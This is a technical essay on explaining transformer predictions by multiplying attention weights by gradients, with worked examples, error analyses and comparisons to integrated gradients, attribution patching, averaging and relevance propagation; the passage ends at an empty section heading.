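The best case for multiplying is that attention weights and gradients may be two factors of one quantity, rather than two flawed measurements of it. Similarly, a worker's pay is hours worked times hourly wage, and ranking workers by either factor alone can give the wrong order of earnings. An attention weight is the fraction of a token's value vector that enters a head's output, and the gradient is the change in the class score per unit of weight. Their product estimates how far the score would fall if the token's contribution to that head were removed.

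### Contributions in a linear model

In a linear model, the product of an input and its gradient is exactly the effect of removing that input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$. If 100,000 dollars goes into the first and 1,000 into the second, the total is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first and 10,000 from the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order. The amounts invested rank them correctly here, but would not if the second amount were 20,000 dollars, because the second investment would then be worth 200,000. The product of amount and gradient gives the correct contributions in both cases.

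Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. If the inputs are investments, the gradient helps someone decide where to put the next dollar, and the product gives the amount that would be missing if they had never made a given investment.

Removal here means setting a value to zero, and the choice of zero matters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that inputs close to the reference value get little attribution. That can be a problem for images, where zero often means black and a black pixel can be evidence. Multiplying by the pixels may also make a map sharper only because the photograph is sharp, which complicates randomization tests. Zero is a more natural reference for attention weights, since a link with no weight carries nothing, so in this respect the argument is stronger for attention than for pixels.

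### The first-order estimate

A transformer is not linear, but its class score is roughly linear for small changes. Take one attention weight with actual value $a$, and let $S(t)$ be the class score when that weight is $t$, the other weights in its row stay fixed, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The removal effect of the link is $S(a)-S(0)$. Near $a$, the score follows a straight line whose slope is the gradient $G$, so

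$$S(0)\approx S(a)-aG\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad S(a)-S(0)\approx aG$$

The product is a first-order estimate, so it uses the slope and ignores the curvature. The exact removal effect is $a$ times the average gradient as the weight goes from zero to $a$. The product uses the gradient at $a$ instead of that average, so it is exact when the gradient is constant and least accurate under saturation, when the gradient has fallen almost to zero by the time the weight reaches $a$.

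The largest term that the estimate leaves out is $-\tfrac12a^2S''(a)$, where $S''$ is the rate at which the gradient changes. This term grows with the square of the weight, so for the same $S''$, the error is 36 times as large for a weight of 0.6 as for a weight of 0.1. The product is therefore least reliable for heavily weighted links, which often rank highest.

To first order, the estimated effect of cutting several links at once, in any heads and any layers, is the sum of their products. The derivation therefore supports adding signed products, but not setting negative products to zero or multiplying the layers' matrices together, both of which are common in practice. Cutting every link to a token's position is also not equivalent to deleting the word, because that position passes on information from other words too.

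Ancona and colleagues tested the same kind of estimate on inputs by comparing gradient times input with the measured effects of removal. In a shallow classifier of film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context, the scores closely matched the effects. In Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the effect.

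### A worked example

In a small example, one head reads three tokens and outputs the class score. Each value vector is a single number, so the output is $f=\sum_j a_jv_j$. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the values are 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0, which gives an output of 0.06 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.36. Since $f$ is linear in the weights, the gradient for each weight is the value it multiplies.

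| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient (equal to the value) | 0.1 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Effect of cutting the link, other weights unchanged | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Effect of masking the token, other weights rescaled | −0.39 | 0.70 | −0.37 |

Attention ranks token 1 first, although the head reads almost nothing from it. Gradient size ranks token 3 first, although the head gives that token little weight. The product ranks token 2 first and gives each link's contribution exactly, including the negative sign for token 3.

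The last row of the table is less favourable. Masking a token stops it from receiving attention, and softmax shares its weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Masking token 1 raises the other two weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The output rises from 0.36 to 0.75, so the removal effect is −0.39. The product gave +0.06, which has the wrong sign.

In general, masking token $j$ leaves an output of $(f-a_jv_j)/(1-a_j)$. Subtracting this from $f$ gives the removal effect:

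$$f-\frac{f-a_jv_j}{1-a_j}=\frac{a_j(v_j-f)}{1-a_j}$$

The sign of the effect of removing a token depends on whether the token's value is above or below the head's current output, not on whether the value is above or below zero. Token 1 has a positive value and receives 60% of the attention, but its value is below the head's output, so the output rises when that attention moves to the other tokens.

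### Which removal?

Both removal effects are valid, but they measure different things. The product estimates the effect of setting one attention weight to zero without redistributing that weight. Deleting a word from a sentence is closer to masking, because the model then divides its attention among the remaining words. The product can therefore score poorly on a deletion test even if it perfectly estimates the effect of zeroing the weight.

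The same backward pass can provide a first-order estimate for either kind of removal. For masking, it is enough to replace $v_j$ in the last formula with the gradient $G_j$, and $f$ with $\bar G=\sum_k a_kG_k$, the average gradient weighted by attention:

$$\frac{a_j(G_j-\bar G)}{1-a_j}$$

The numerator is also the gradient with respect to the query-key matching score, before softmax. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives it in an equivalent form. In the three-token example, its values are −0.156, 0.492 and −0.336, all of which have the right sign for masking. So gradients taken before softmax estimate the effect of a different removal from gradients taken after it.

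That doesn't make masking the better standard, because masking tokens one at a time can miss their combined effect. Edin and colleagues give an example in which a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. If a developer masks either of the first two tokens, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Each token therefore appears irrelevant, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which either soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner. The product gives each token 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the effect of removing both.

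Edin and colleagues call this takeover attention self-repair, and they looked for it among the most important 1% of links in language models. They counted a case when several links had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained such cases, and the average number ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest matching scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. They conclude that the choice between individual and joint removal depends on the causal question.

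Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and that its scores have meaning only relative to that definition. A better formula cannot fit all definitions at once. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied match the effects of removing groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. An attention-gradient product can be faithful to a particular kind of removal, and anyone who claims that it is faithful should specify which kind.

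### Self-attention attribution

Even for the removal it is meant to estimate, the product relies on the gradient at a single point. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms, instead averages the gradient while the input moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value. Self-attention attribution, a method from 2021, does the same with attention weights. It takes one layer, multiplies all its attention weights by a factor $\alpha$, and averages the gradient as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1:

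$$\text{Attr}^{(h)}=A^{(h)}\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A^{(h)}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $A$ stands for the attention weights of all the layer's heads and $A^{(h)}$ for those of head $h$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps.

The method gains completeness, meaning that the scores of all the links in the layer add up to $S_c(A)-S_c(0)$, the difference between the class score with the layer's attention and without it. This holds because the class score changes with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the sum of each weight times its gradient, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Scores from the plain product need not add up to this difference.

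Suppose the class score in the three-token example is capped at 0.2. The head's output of 0.36 is above the cap, so small changes have no effect, and every gradient and every product is zero. But as $\alpha$ increases from zero, the class score rises until it reaches the cap at $\alpha=0.56$. Averaging the gradient over the whole path gives token scores of 0.03, 0.33 and −0.17, which add up to the class score of 0.2.

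Completeness determines only the sum of the scores. In this example, cutting the link to token 2 would lower the class score by 0.44, not 0.33. Cutting the link to token 1 or token 3 would change nothing, because the output would stay above the limit. The method divides up the effect of removing all the layer's attention at once, which is another kind of removal.

It also takes more computation. With 20 steps, a 12-layer model needs 240 forward and backward passes, while the plain product needs one of each. Along the path, each row of weights sums to less than one, which never happens in normal use. Completeness holds separately for each layer, so adding up the scores from several layers would count much of the same output more than once.

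### Removing whole heads

The developers of self-attention attribution used its scores to pick out the important heads in BERT, and found that they could prune others with little loss of performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had already chosen heads to prune with the plain first-order estimate. They gave each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies its output, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and took the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the switch. By the chain rule, this is the head's output times the gradient for that output. It is also the sum of the attention-gradient products over all the head's links, provided that $G$ is the gradient of the loss:

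$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\xi_h}=\sum_{i,j}A^{(h)}_{ij}G^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Michel and colleagues averaged the absolute value of this number over many texts and removed the heads with the lowest scores first. They could prune about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable drop in performance. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone took longer and gave worse results.

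This is weaker evidence for the estimate than it may seem, because most heads were dispensable anyway. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing four of them improved the translations. With so many harmless heads, a rough score is enough to find them. Pruning also requires the score to identify only the least important heads, while an attribution has to identify what matters most.

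*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) still uses this first-order score, adding a quadratic term to bound the rise in loss from masking heads. It also points out that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores when their outputs are comparable. A good estimate of a head's removal effect therefore gives no information about which tokens were responsible.

### How well the estimate holds in language models

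Research on the internal workings of language models provides more direct tests, such as activation patching. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers run it again with different names, copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first, and measure how much less the model favours "Mary". This measures the effect of each component exactly but needs a separate run for every component.

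Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. If copying changes a component's activation by $\delta$, the estimate is $\delta$ multiplied by the gradient. The attention-gradient product uses the same approximation, with zero as the replacement value. The tests below mostly replace the outputs of heads and neurons with values from another text, so their error rates may not apply exactly to attention weights.

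*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early comparison, found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and measured effects for the connections between components. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and the paper infers that the estimates were about twice the measured effects. But an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a least-squares line has about that slope when the two sets of scores are equally spread out. The slope may therefore reflect scatter more than consistent overestimation.

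Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest measured effects in each case and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. They also tried adding the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps along the way from one activation to the other. Some of their results, as percentage errors, were:

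| Model and task | First-order estimate | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

For names, curvature explains most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, the change in activation is so large that a single second-order step overshoots. On the factual tasks, smaller steps should have brought the estimate rapidly closer to the true effect, but the errors hardly changed. Something other than smooth curvature probably causes the errors there, so the highest error rates may not be a fair measure of the first-order approximation.

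The estimated rankings were also imperfect, and their correlation with the true rankings (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. Attribution patching still found 95% of the 20 most important heads for the name task in GPT-2. One head it misjudged ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, which was less than a quarter of the true value.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The product was perfect in the three-token example because a head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights, but in a full network that output still has to pass through every later layer. *AtP* (2024) identifies another source of error inside the attention step. Gradients approximate the softmax poorly when attention is saturated, so attribution patching can miss important queries and keys. The attention-gradient product avoids this error in its own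 layer because it takes the gradient after softmax, though the gradient still passes through softmax in later layers.

Averaging over many texts doesn't reliably remove the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors often have the same sign and recur in the same components. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. This regularity let them correct some of the error. On a single text, they measured a few components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the typical error they found. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in a model with 9 billion parameters and by 14% to 18% in one with 32 billion, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

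They also used exact measurements on some texts to correct the estimate of each component's average effect on other texts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual questions but raised it by 52% for the name task in one of the two models, possibly because they measured the components with the largest estimated effects on each text first. A component's error on the texts where it was measured may differ from its average error.

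## The argument that the product keeps or enlarges errors

One objection to multiplying attention by gradients is that multiplication cancels only some errors, passes others on unchanged, and can make some larger. Besides estimating a removal effect, one reason to multiply them is that each signal is unreliable alone and the two might correct each other. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. They score each attention head by the size of its gradients and by how concentrated its attention is, and argue that the combination is more robust than either score alone.

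### Two noisy votes on relevance

Suppose every token has a true relevance $r$, and that the attention weight $a$ and the size of the gradient $g$ are two imperfect measurements of it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the errors are easiest to follow there:

$$\log a=\log r+e_a,\qquad \log g=\log r+e_g$$

Let $\log r$ have variance $\tau^2$ across tokens, and let both errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. The signal-to-noise ratio of either measurement alone is $\tau^2/\sigma^2$. The logarithm of the product is $2\log r+e_a+e_g$, in which the signal has variance $4\tau^2$ and the noise has variance $2\sigma^2(1+\rho)$. The ratio for the product is therefore

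$$\frac{4\tau^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\rho)}=\frac{2}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the errors are independent, multiplying doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. If their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the ratio rises by a third, and if they are identical, it doesn't rise. When signal and noise are equally strong in each measurement, a single measurement has a correlation of 0.71 with the logarithm of true relevance. The product has a correlation of 0.82 with independent errors and 0.76 with $\rho=0.5$.

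The product also exaggerates differences between tokens. If a shared error doubles both a token's attention weight and its gradient, the token's score quadruples. True differences grow in the same way. If both measurements are proportional to relevance, a token twice as relevant as another gets four times the score.

The result changes if one factor carries no information about relevance. If $\log g$ is pure noise, independent of the error in attention and equal to it in variance, the product has the same signal as attention alone but twice the noise variance, so its signal-to-noise ratio is half as large. A factor that carries some signal can also make the product worse. With independent errors, the product beats the better factor only if the worse factor has less than three times its noise variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times.

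In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) tested a different product and each of its factors, so their results can be used to check this reasoning. One factor is the length of a token's input vector, and the other is the score that the model's classifier gives to that token's own final vector. For classification tasks, they removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the fall in the predicted probability, so higher numbers are better. For sentence similarity, they measured how accurate the model remained, so lower numbers are better.

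| Model and task | Random order | Vector length | Classifier score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews (higher is better) | 0.245 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 |
| Llama 2, inference between sentences (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| Llama 2, matching questions to answers (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| DeBERTa, sentence similarity (lower is better) | 0.430 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.320 |

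With BERT, both factors were better than random and the product beat both. With Llama 2 on questions and answers, vector length did worse than random and made the product worse than the classifier score alone. Multiplication did the most harm with DeBERTa, where the classifier score was barely better than random and multiplying by it removed more than half of the advantage that vector length had on its own. On inference between sentences, a useless factor did no harm, perhaps because vector lengths varied too little to reorder the tokens. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, the product beat both factors in seven, tied with the better one in one and lost to it in four.

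### Whether attention and gradients share errors

The benefit of multiplying depends on $\rho$. There is reason to expect attention and its gradient to share some errors, because both come from the same forward pass.

Attention weights and their gradients both describe positions in a layer rather than words. If an early layer has copied the content of "not" into the position of "good", a later layer may attend strongly to that position, and the class score may be very sensitive to that attention. Both factors are then large for "good", although the information came from "not".

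The attention weight and the gradient also describe only the run that took place. If another head would take over when a link is removed, they may not reflect this.

Attention also affects gradients directly. If $o_i$ is a head's output for token $i$ and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, the gradient that reaches $v_j$ through that head is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}$$

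The gradients themselves contain attention weights as factors. Gradients in early layers have passed back through the attention of all later layers, so a token that draws misleadingly high attention throughout the network may also get a large gradient. This matters most for AttCAT, which multiplies attention by the gradient with respect to a token's whole vector. The gradient with respect to a single attention weight does not contain that weight as a factor, but it still depends on attention in later layers.

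When the errors in attention and gradients go in opposite directions, the product does better than it would if they were independent. This can happen with BERT's separator token, which has large attention weights and small gradients, but it hardly ever happens with ordinary words.

We can't infer $\rho$ from how well attention and gradients agree, because shared errors produce agreement just as shared relevance does. If the two logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, signal and noise could be equally strong in each, with independent errors, and multiplying would double the signal-to-noise ratio. But it could also be that neither reflects relevance at all and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the product doesn't reflect relevance either. Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure of relevance, such as removal effects.

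### Signs that attention cannot correct

The noisy-votes calculation covers only the size of a score. The product takes its sign from the gradient alone, even when that sign is wrong. Suppose the class score depends on one attention weight $t$ as $S(t)=4t-5t^2$, and the actual weight is 0.5. The class score is then 0.75, and cutting the link would reduce it to zero, so the link supports the class. But the class score peaks at $t=0.4$, so at 0.5 the gradient is −1 and the product is −0.5. Rectification turns this into zero, which removes the link from the attribution.

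Rectification also discards correct negative scores, such as the one for "good" in the restaurant review. Developers can avoid this loss by keeping the signs. Cui and colleagues tested the signed product by joining 5,000 photographs to a picture of a zebra and then removing patches. When they removed the lowest-scored patches first, the signed version did clearly better than the rectified one. It removed the zebra first, which helped the model recognise the main object. When they removed the highest-scored patches first, the two versions performed about equally. Signs therefore helped to find opposing evidence, which the researchers had added on purpose, but made little difference to finding supporting evidence.

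They also used signed scores to investigate a photograph labelled "kite", a bird of prey, that the model had classed as a bald eagle. Comparing the scores for the two classes, they found that the bird's white head counted as evidence for "kite". They then checked the training data and found that many images labelled "kite" showed bald eagles. Training on these mislabelled images would produce that association, which supports the sign of the score.

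### When one factor is zero

The product of attention and gradient is zero whenever either factor is zero. When the attention weight is zero, a score of zero is usually correct, because removing a link with no weight changes nothing. A zero gradient is ambiguous, because the link may be irrelevant or the output may be saturated.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that in BLIP, a model that judges whether a caption fits a picture, maps for individual words can vanish in the later layers as their gradients approach zero. Some of these zeros may be correct, because the other positions in the last layer cannot affect the answer if the model computes it from the class token alone. A blank map doesn't show whether its zeros are correct.

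The product reflects the value vectors and feed-forward steps only through the gradient, so if the gradient is wrong, multiplying it by attention can't recover their effects.

A small example shows how much a zero gradient can hide. One head reads three tokens, and the output is the weighted sum of their values, up to a limit of 1:

$$f=\min\Big(1,\;\sum_j a_jv_j\Big)$$

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
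|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of cutting the link | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention times the averaged gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2, well above the limit, so small changes don't affect the output and every gradient is zero. Cutting link 1 reduces the sum to 0.5, and the output falls by half. Cutting either of the other links leaves the output at 1. Attention alone correctly ranks link 1 first, but multiplying by the gradients gives all three links a score of zero, which loses that ranking.

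Attention gives the correct answer in this example partly by luck. If the values were 0, 10 and 0, the sum would still be 2 and only link 2 would matter, but attention would still rank link 1 first. The example also depends on the type of removal. If a developer masks token 1, softmax raises the other two weights to 0.5 each, so the sum is 1.25 and the output stays at 1. Masking either of the other tokens also leaves the output at 1, so the product's zeros are correct for this type of removal.

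A hard limit is also an extreme case. If the output were $1-e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the weighted sum, it would level off gradually. The products would be 0.20, 0.07 and 0, while the effects of cutting the links would be 0.47, 0.09 and 0. The products rank the links correctly because the flattening shrinks all the gradients by the same factor. In a similar example with one feature, from Sarpong and Commey, removing the feature lowers the output by 0.993, but its gradient times input is only 0.034. Saturation at a final step that all tokens share may therefore distort sizes more than ranks. Saturation in separate units inside the network is more likely to change the order, since it can shrink the gradients of some tokens and not others.

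### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced one remedy for saturation, a method of the same name that averages gradients along a path. In the three-link example, the sum reaches the limit halfway along the path, so each average gradient is half the link's value. The scores become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to the output of 1 and rank link 1 first. Link 2 gets some credit even though cutting it alone would not change the output.

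Hao and colleagues compared integrated scores with the plain first-order score by using each to choose which of BERT's heads to prune. On a natural language inference task, with only 10% of the heads left, BERT was about 60% accurate with integrated scores and about 40% accurate with the first-order score. The two methods otherwise performed similarly. They also summarised each head differently, one by its largest single attribution and the other by a total, so integration may not explain the whole gap.

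Integration also requires choosing a starting point. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that the method assumes a neutral reference state, which a standard transformer rarely has. Setting some attention to zero leaves other heads and the residual paths active, so the model still processes the input.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a failure in language models when gradients were integrated along a path from an input of zeros to the full text. The scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they contain. The path changed the input vectors, so the same failure might not occur when only attention weights change.

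Rescaling takes less computation than integration but fixes less. Buratti and colleagues adjust the gradients in every layer to the same overall size before combining them with attention, so that a layer with small gradients isn't ignored. But multiplying all the gradients in a layer by one number cannot change their order or restore a gradient that is zero.

### Errors across layers

Multiplying the matrices of successive layers can also compound errors. If every layer overstates a link by 20%, a path through 12 such links comes out almost nine times too strong, since $1.2^{12}\approx8.9$. Errors that recur in every layer like this do not cancel, whereas independent errors of the same size partly cancel and would typically leave the path wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Adding up many paths can average out some of the remaining error, and the identity matrix allows paths to skip layers.

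In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) identified a related problem they call vanishing attributions, in which multiplying small numbers layer after layer can leave almost nothing. On the image transformer ViT Base, the method of Ferrando and colleagues gave nearly blank maps and did worse than a random ranking, although it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. Generic Attention Explainability didn't have this problem on any of the three models they tested, probably because each update adds non-negative numbers to the existing scores, so a score can never fall. It still did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large.

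The solution that Mehri and colleagues propose is to add layers instead of multiplying them. Let $f_\ell$ be the part of the network from layer $\ell$ onwards, $x_\ell$ its input and $E$ any attribution method. Their first technique, PLUS, applies the method from every starting layer and adds the maps:

$$\text{PLUS}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}E(f_\ell,x_\ell)$$

SkipPLUS starts the sum at the middle layer. Grad-SAM fits this scheme too, as Generic Attention Explainability with its layers added instead of multiplied.

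Early layers can add noise even when a method doesn't multiply separate maps for each layer. DecompX, which instead follows each token's contribution through the network, still gave noisy results when it started from the first layer. Starting later helped considerably. DecompX with SkipPLUS had the best deletion and insertion results on all three models, except for insertion on EVA Large, where it came close to the best. It also did best in segmentation tests, which covered the two models trained on everyday photographs but not the one trained on X-rays.

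Mehri and colleagues chose the middle layer after trying the alternatives, so some of its success may come from that selection, although the same rule worked on several models. By the middle of the network, each position already contains information from other patches, and a sum that skips the earlier layers cannot trace that information back to its source.

### Multiplying compared with averaging

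Averaging is another way to combine unreliable attributions, and it has a guarantee that multiplication lacks. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, assumed that a true attribution $E^*$ exists, even if nobody knows it. For $J$ methods with attributions $E_j$ and average $\bar E$, they showed that

$$\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-E^*\|^2=\|\bar E-E^*\|^2+\frac1J\sum_j\|E_j-\bar E\|^2$$

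The left side is the average squared error of the methods. The last term measures how much they disagree. It is never negative, so the squared error of the average score cannot be larger than the methods' average squared error. Suppose a token's true score is 0.8 and two methods give it 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, or 0.10 on average. The average score, 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01, and the remaining 0.09 is the disagreement term.

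The guarantee compares the average with the typical method, so the average can still do worse than the best one. If one method gave exactly 0.8 and the other gave 1.2, the average of 1.0 would be worse than the first method alone. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proved a similar result for ordinary distance and concluded that aggregating does better than using one method alone. Its proof supports only the weaker claim that the average does at least as well as the methods do on average.

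Experiments differ on whether averaging beats the best single method. Rieger and Hansen averaged five gradient-based methods on five image networks, and the average matched or beat the best of them every time. On one network it scored 81.1, against 77.8 for the best single method, in a test that removed the highest-scored regions first. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, found that the plain average did worse than Grad-CAM alone on DeiT, an image transformer. Measured against the actual effects of altering pixels, the average had an error of 0.449 and Grad-CAM 0.385. Choosing separate weights for each prediction, using a sample of measured effects, reduced the error to 0.335. They warn that a weakness common to all the methods can remain under any such weighting.

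These proofs do not extend to products, because they require the combined score to be a weighted average. If two methods both give a token its true score of 0.8, their average is 0.8 but their product is 0.64, so multiplying introduces an error. A similar guarantee holds for the geometric mean, $\sqrt{ag}$, which ranks tokens in the same order as the product. Its logarithm is the average of the two scores' logarithms, so its squared error on the log scale is no greater than the average of the two methods' squared errors. But the guarantee fails when a score is zero or negative. Methods such as Grad-SAM also add products over heads and layers before ranking the tokens, so their rankings can differ from those the geometric mean would give.

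In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one attribution gives two features the scores −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Averaging the two gives −0.5 and 0.5, which reflects both attributions, while multiplying them gives zero for both features. Averaging would also have kept link 1 ranked first in the saturation example. But averaging is not always better. In the earlier three-token example, where the product gave every link's contribution exactly, averaging attention with the rescaled sizes of the gradients would have given the tokens almost equal scores of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34.

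Multiplying maps works best when they highlight too much and works badly when they leave things out. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, compare multiplication to a logical "and", since a region must score highly on every map to remain in the product. Their method, RefineCAM, multiplies Grad-CAM-style maps from different layers to remove noisy detail, but they acknowledge that it cannot recover a region that the original maps missed. They scored the maps on a combination of pixel removal, compactness and consistency. Multiplying improved the score for 13 of 20 combinations of model and method. It lowered the score for four of the five methods on Swin-Tiny, the only transformer tested, and for Guided Grad-CAM, itself a product, on all four models.

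They also found that the product scored higher than the geometric mean for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. Both rank the pixels identically, so they should perform equally when pixels are removed in that order. The product's advantage must then come from the other parts of the score, which reward compact and consistent maps, rather than from finding more important pixels.

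Another option is to learn how much each head's attention should count. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, masked regions of images, measured how much less likely the model's words became, and fitted one weight per head to predict these effects. On Qwen3-VL, a model that reasons about images, the weighted sum of the heads' attention scored 0.72 for agreement with the measured effects. A plain average across heads scored 0.40, and random scores got 0.31. Attention therefore contained far more information about the effects of masking than the plain average captured. The weighted sum could extract it without gradients, but the researchers first had to measure enough masking effects to fit the weights.

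## The argument for correcting the gradient first

Some researchers think the problem lies in the gradient itself. Multiplying by attention can't restore a gradient that is zero or fix one with the wrong sign, so they first change how the backward pass computes the gradient and then multiply it by another quantity.

Their main standard is conservation, which requires the inputs' scores to add up to the output. In self-attention attribution, this property is called completeness and holds for one layer at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of methods on which Transformer Attribution bases its propagated relevance, applies the standard throughout the network. If the class score is 4, the tokens' relevance should total 4 at every layer.

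### How transformers lose the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined where gradient times input breaks the rule that scores should add up to the output. The sum of gradient times input over all inputs is the rate at which the output grows as all inputs are scaled up together. In a linear model with no constant term, raising every input by 1% raises the output by 1%, so the scores add up to the output. Two parts of a transformer don't scale in proportion like this.

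One is layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Enlarging the whole vector enlarges the standard deviation equally, so the result stays the same and the scores add up to almost zero. If $x$ is the vector before normalization and $y$ the vector after it, the totals are related by

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

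where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

For example, the vector (2, 2, −2, −2) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1). If the class score is three times the first normalized number plus the second, it equals 4.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
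|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Input times ordinary gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with the standard deviation held constant | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Input times that gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The ordinary gradient describes small changes correctly, since doubling the vector would leave the class score at 4, but it doesn't divide that score among the vector's numbers. Holding the standard deviation constant when computing the gradient gives each number its share of the score. The third and fourth numbers get credit because they lower the mean that LayerNorm subtracts.

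The other part is the attention head. Enlarging the tokens' vectors enlarges what the head reads, but it also changes the queries and keys, and so the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derived the effect on the total for the case where the matching scores and the vectors average zero under the attention weights:

$$\sum R_{\text{in}}=\sum R_{\text{out}}+2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(q,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial y_i}$$

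Here $y_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, and $\text{Cov}_i$ is the attention-weighted covariance between the matching scores $q$ and the vectors $x$. The extra term has a factor of 2 because it arises once through the keys and once through the queries. It is unlikely to be zero, because the model computes the matching scores from the vectors. Some heads can therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

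### Holding attention and the normalizer constant

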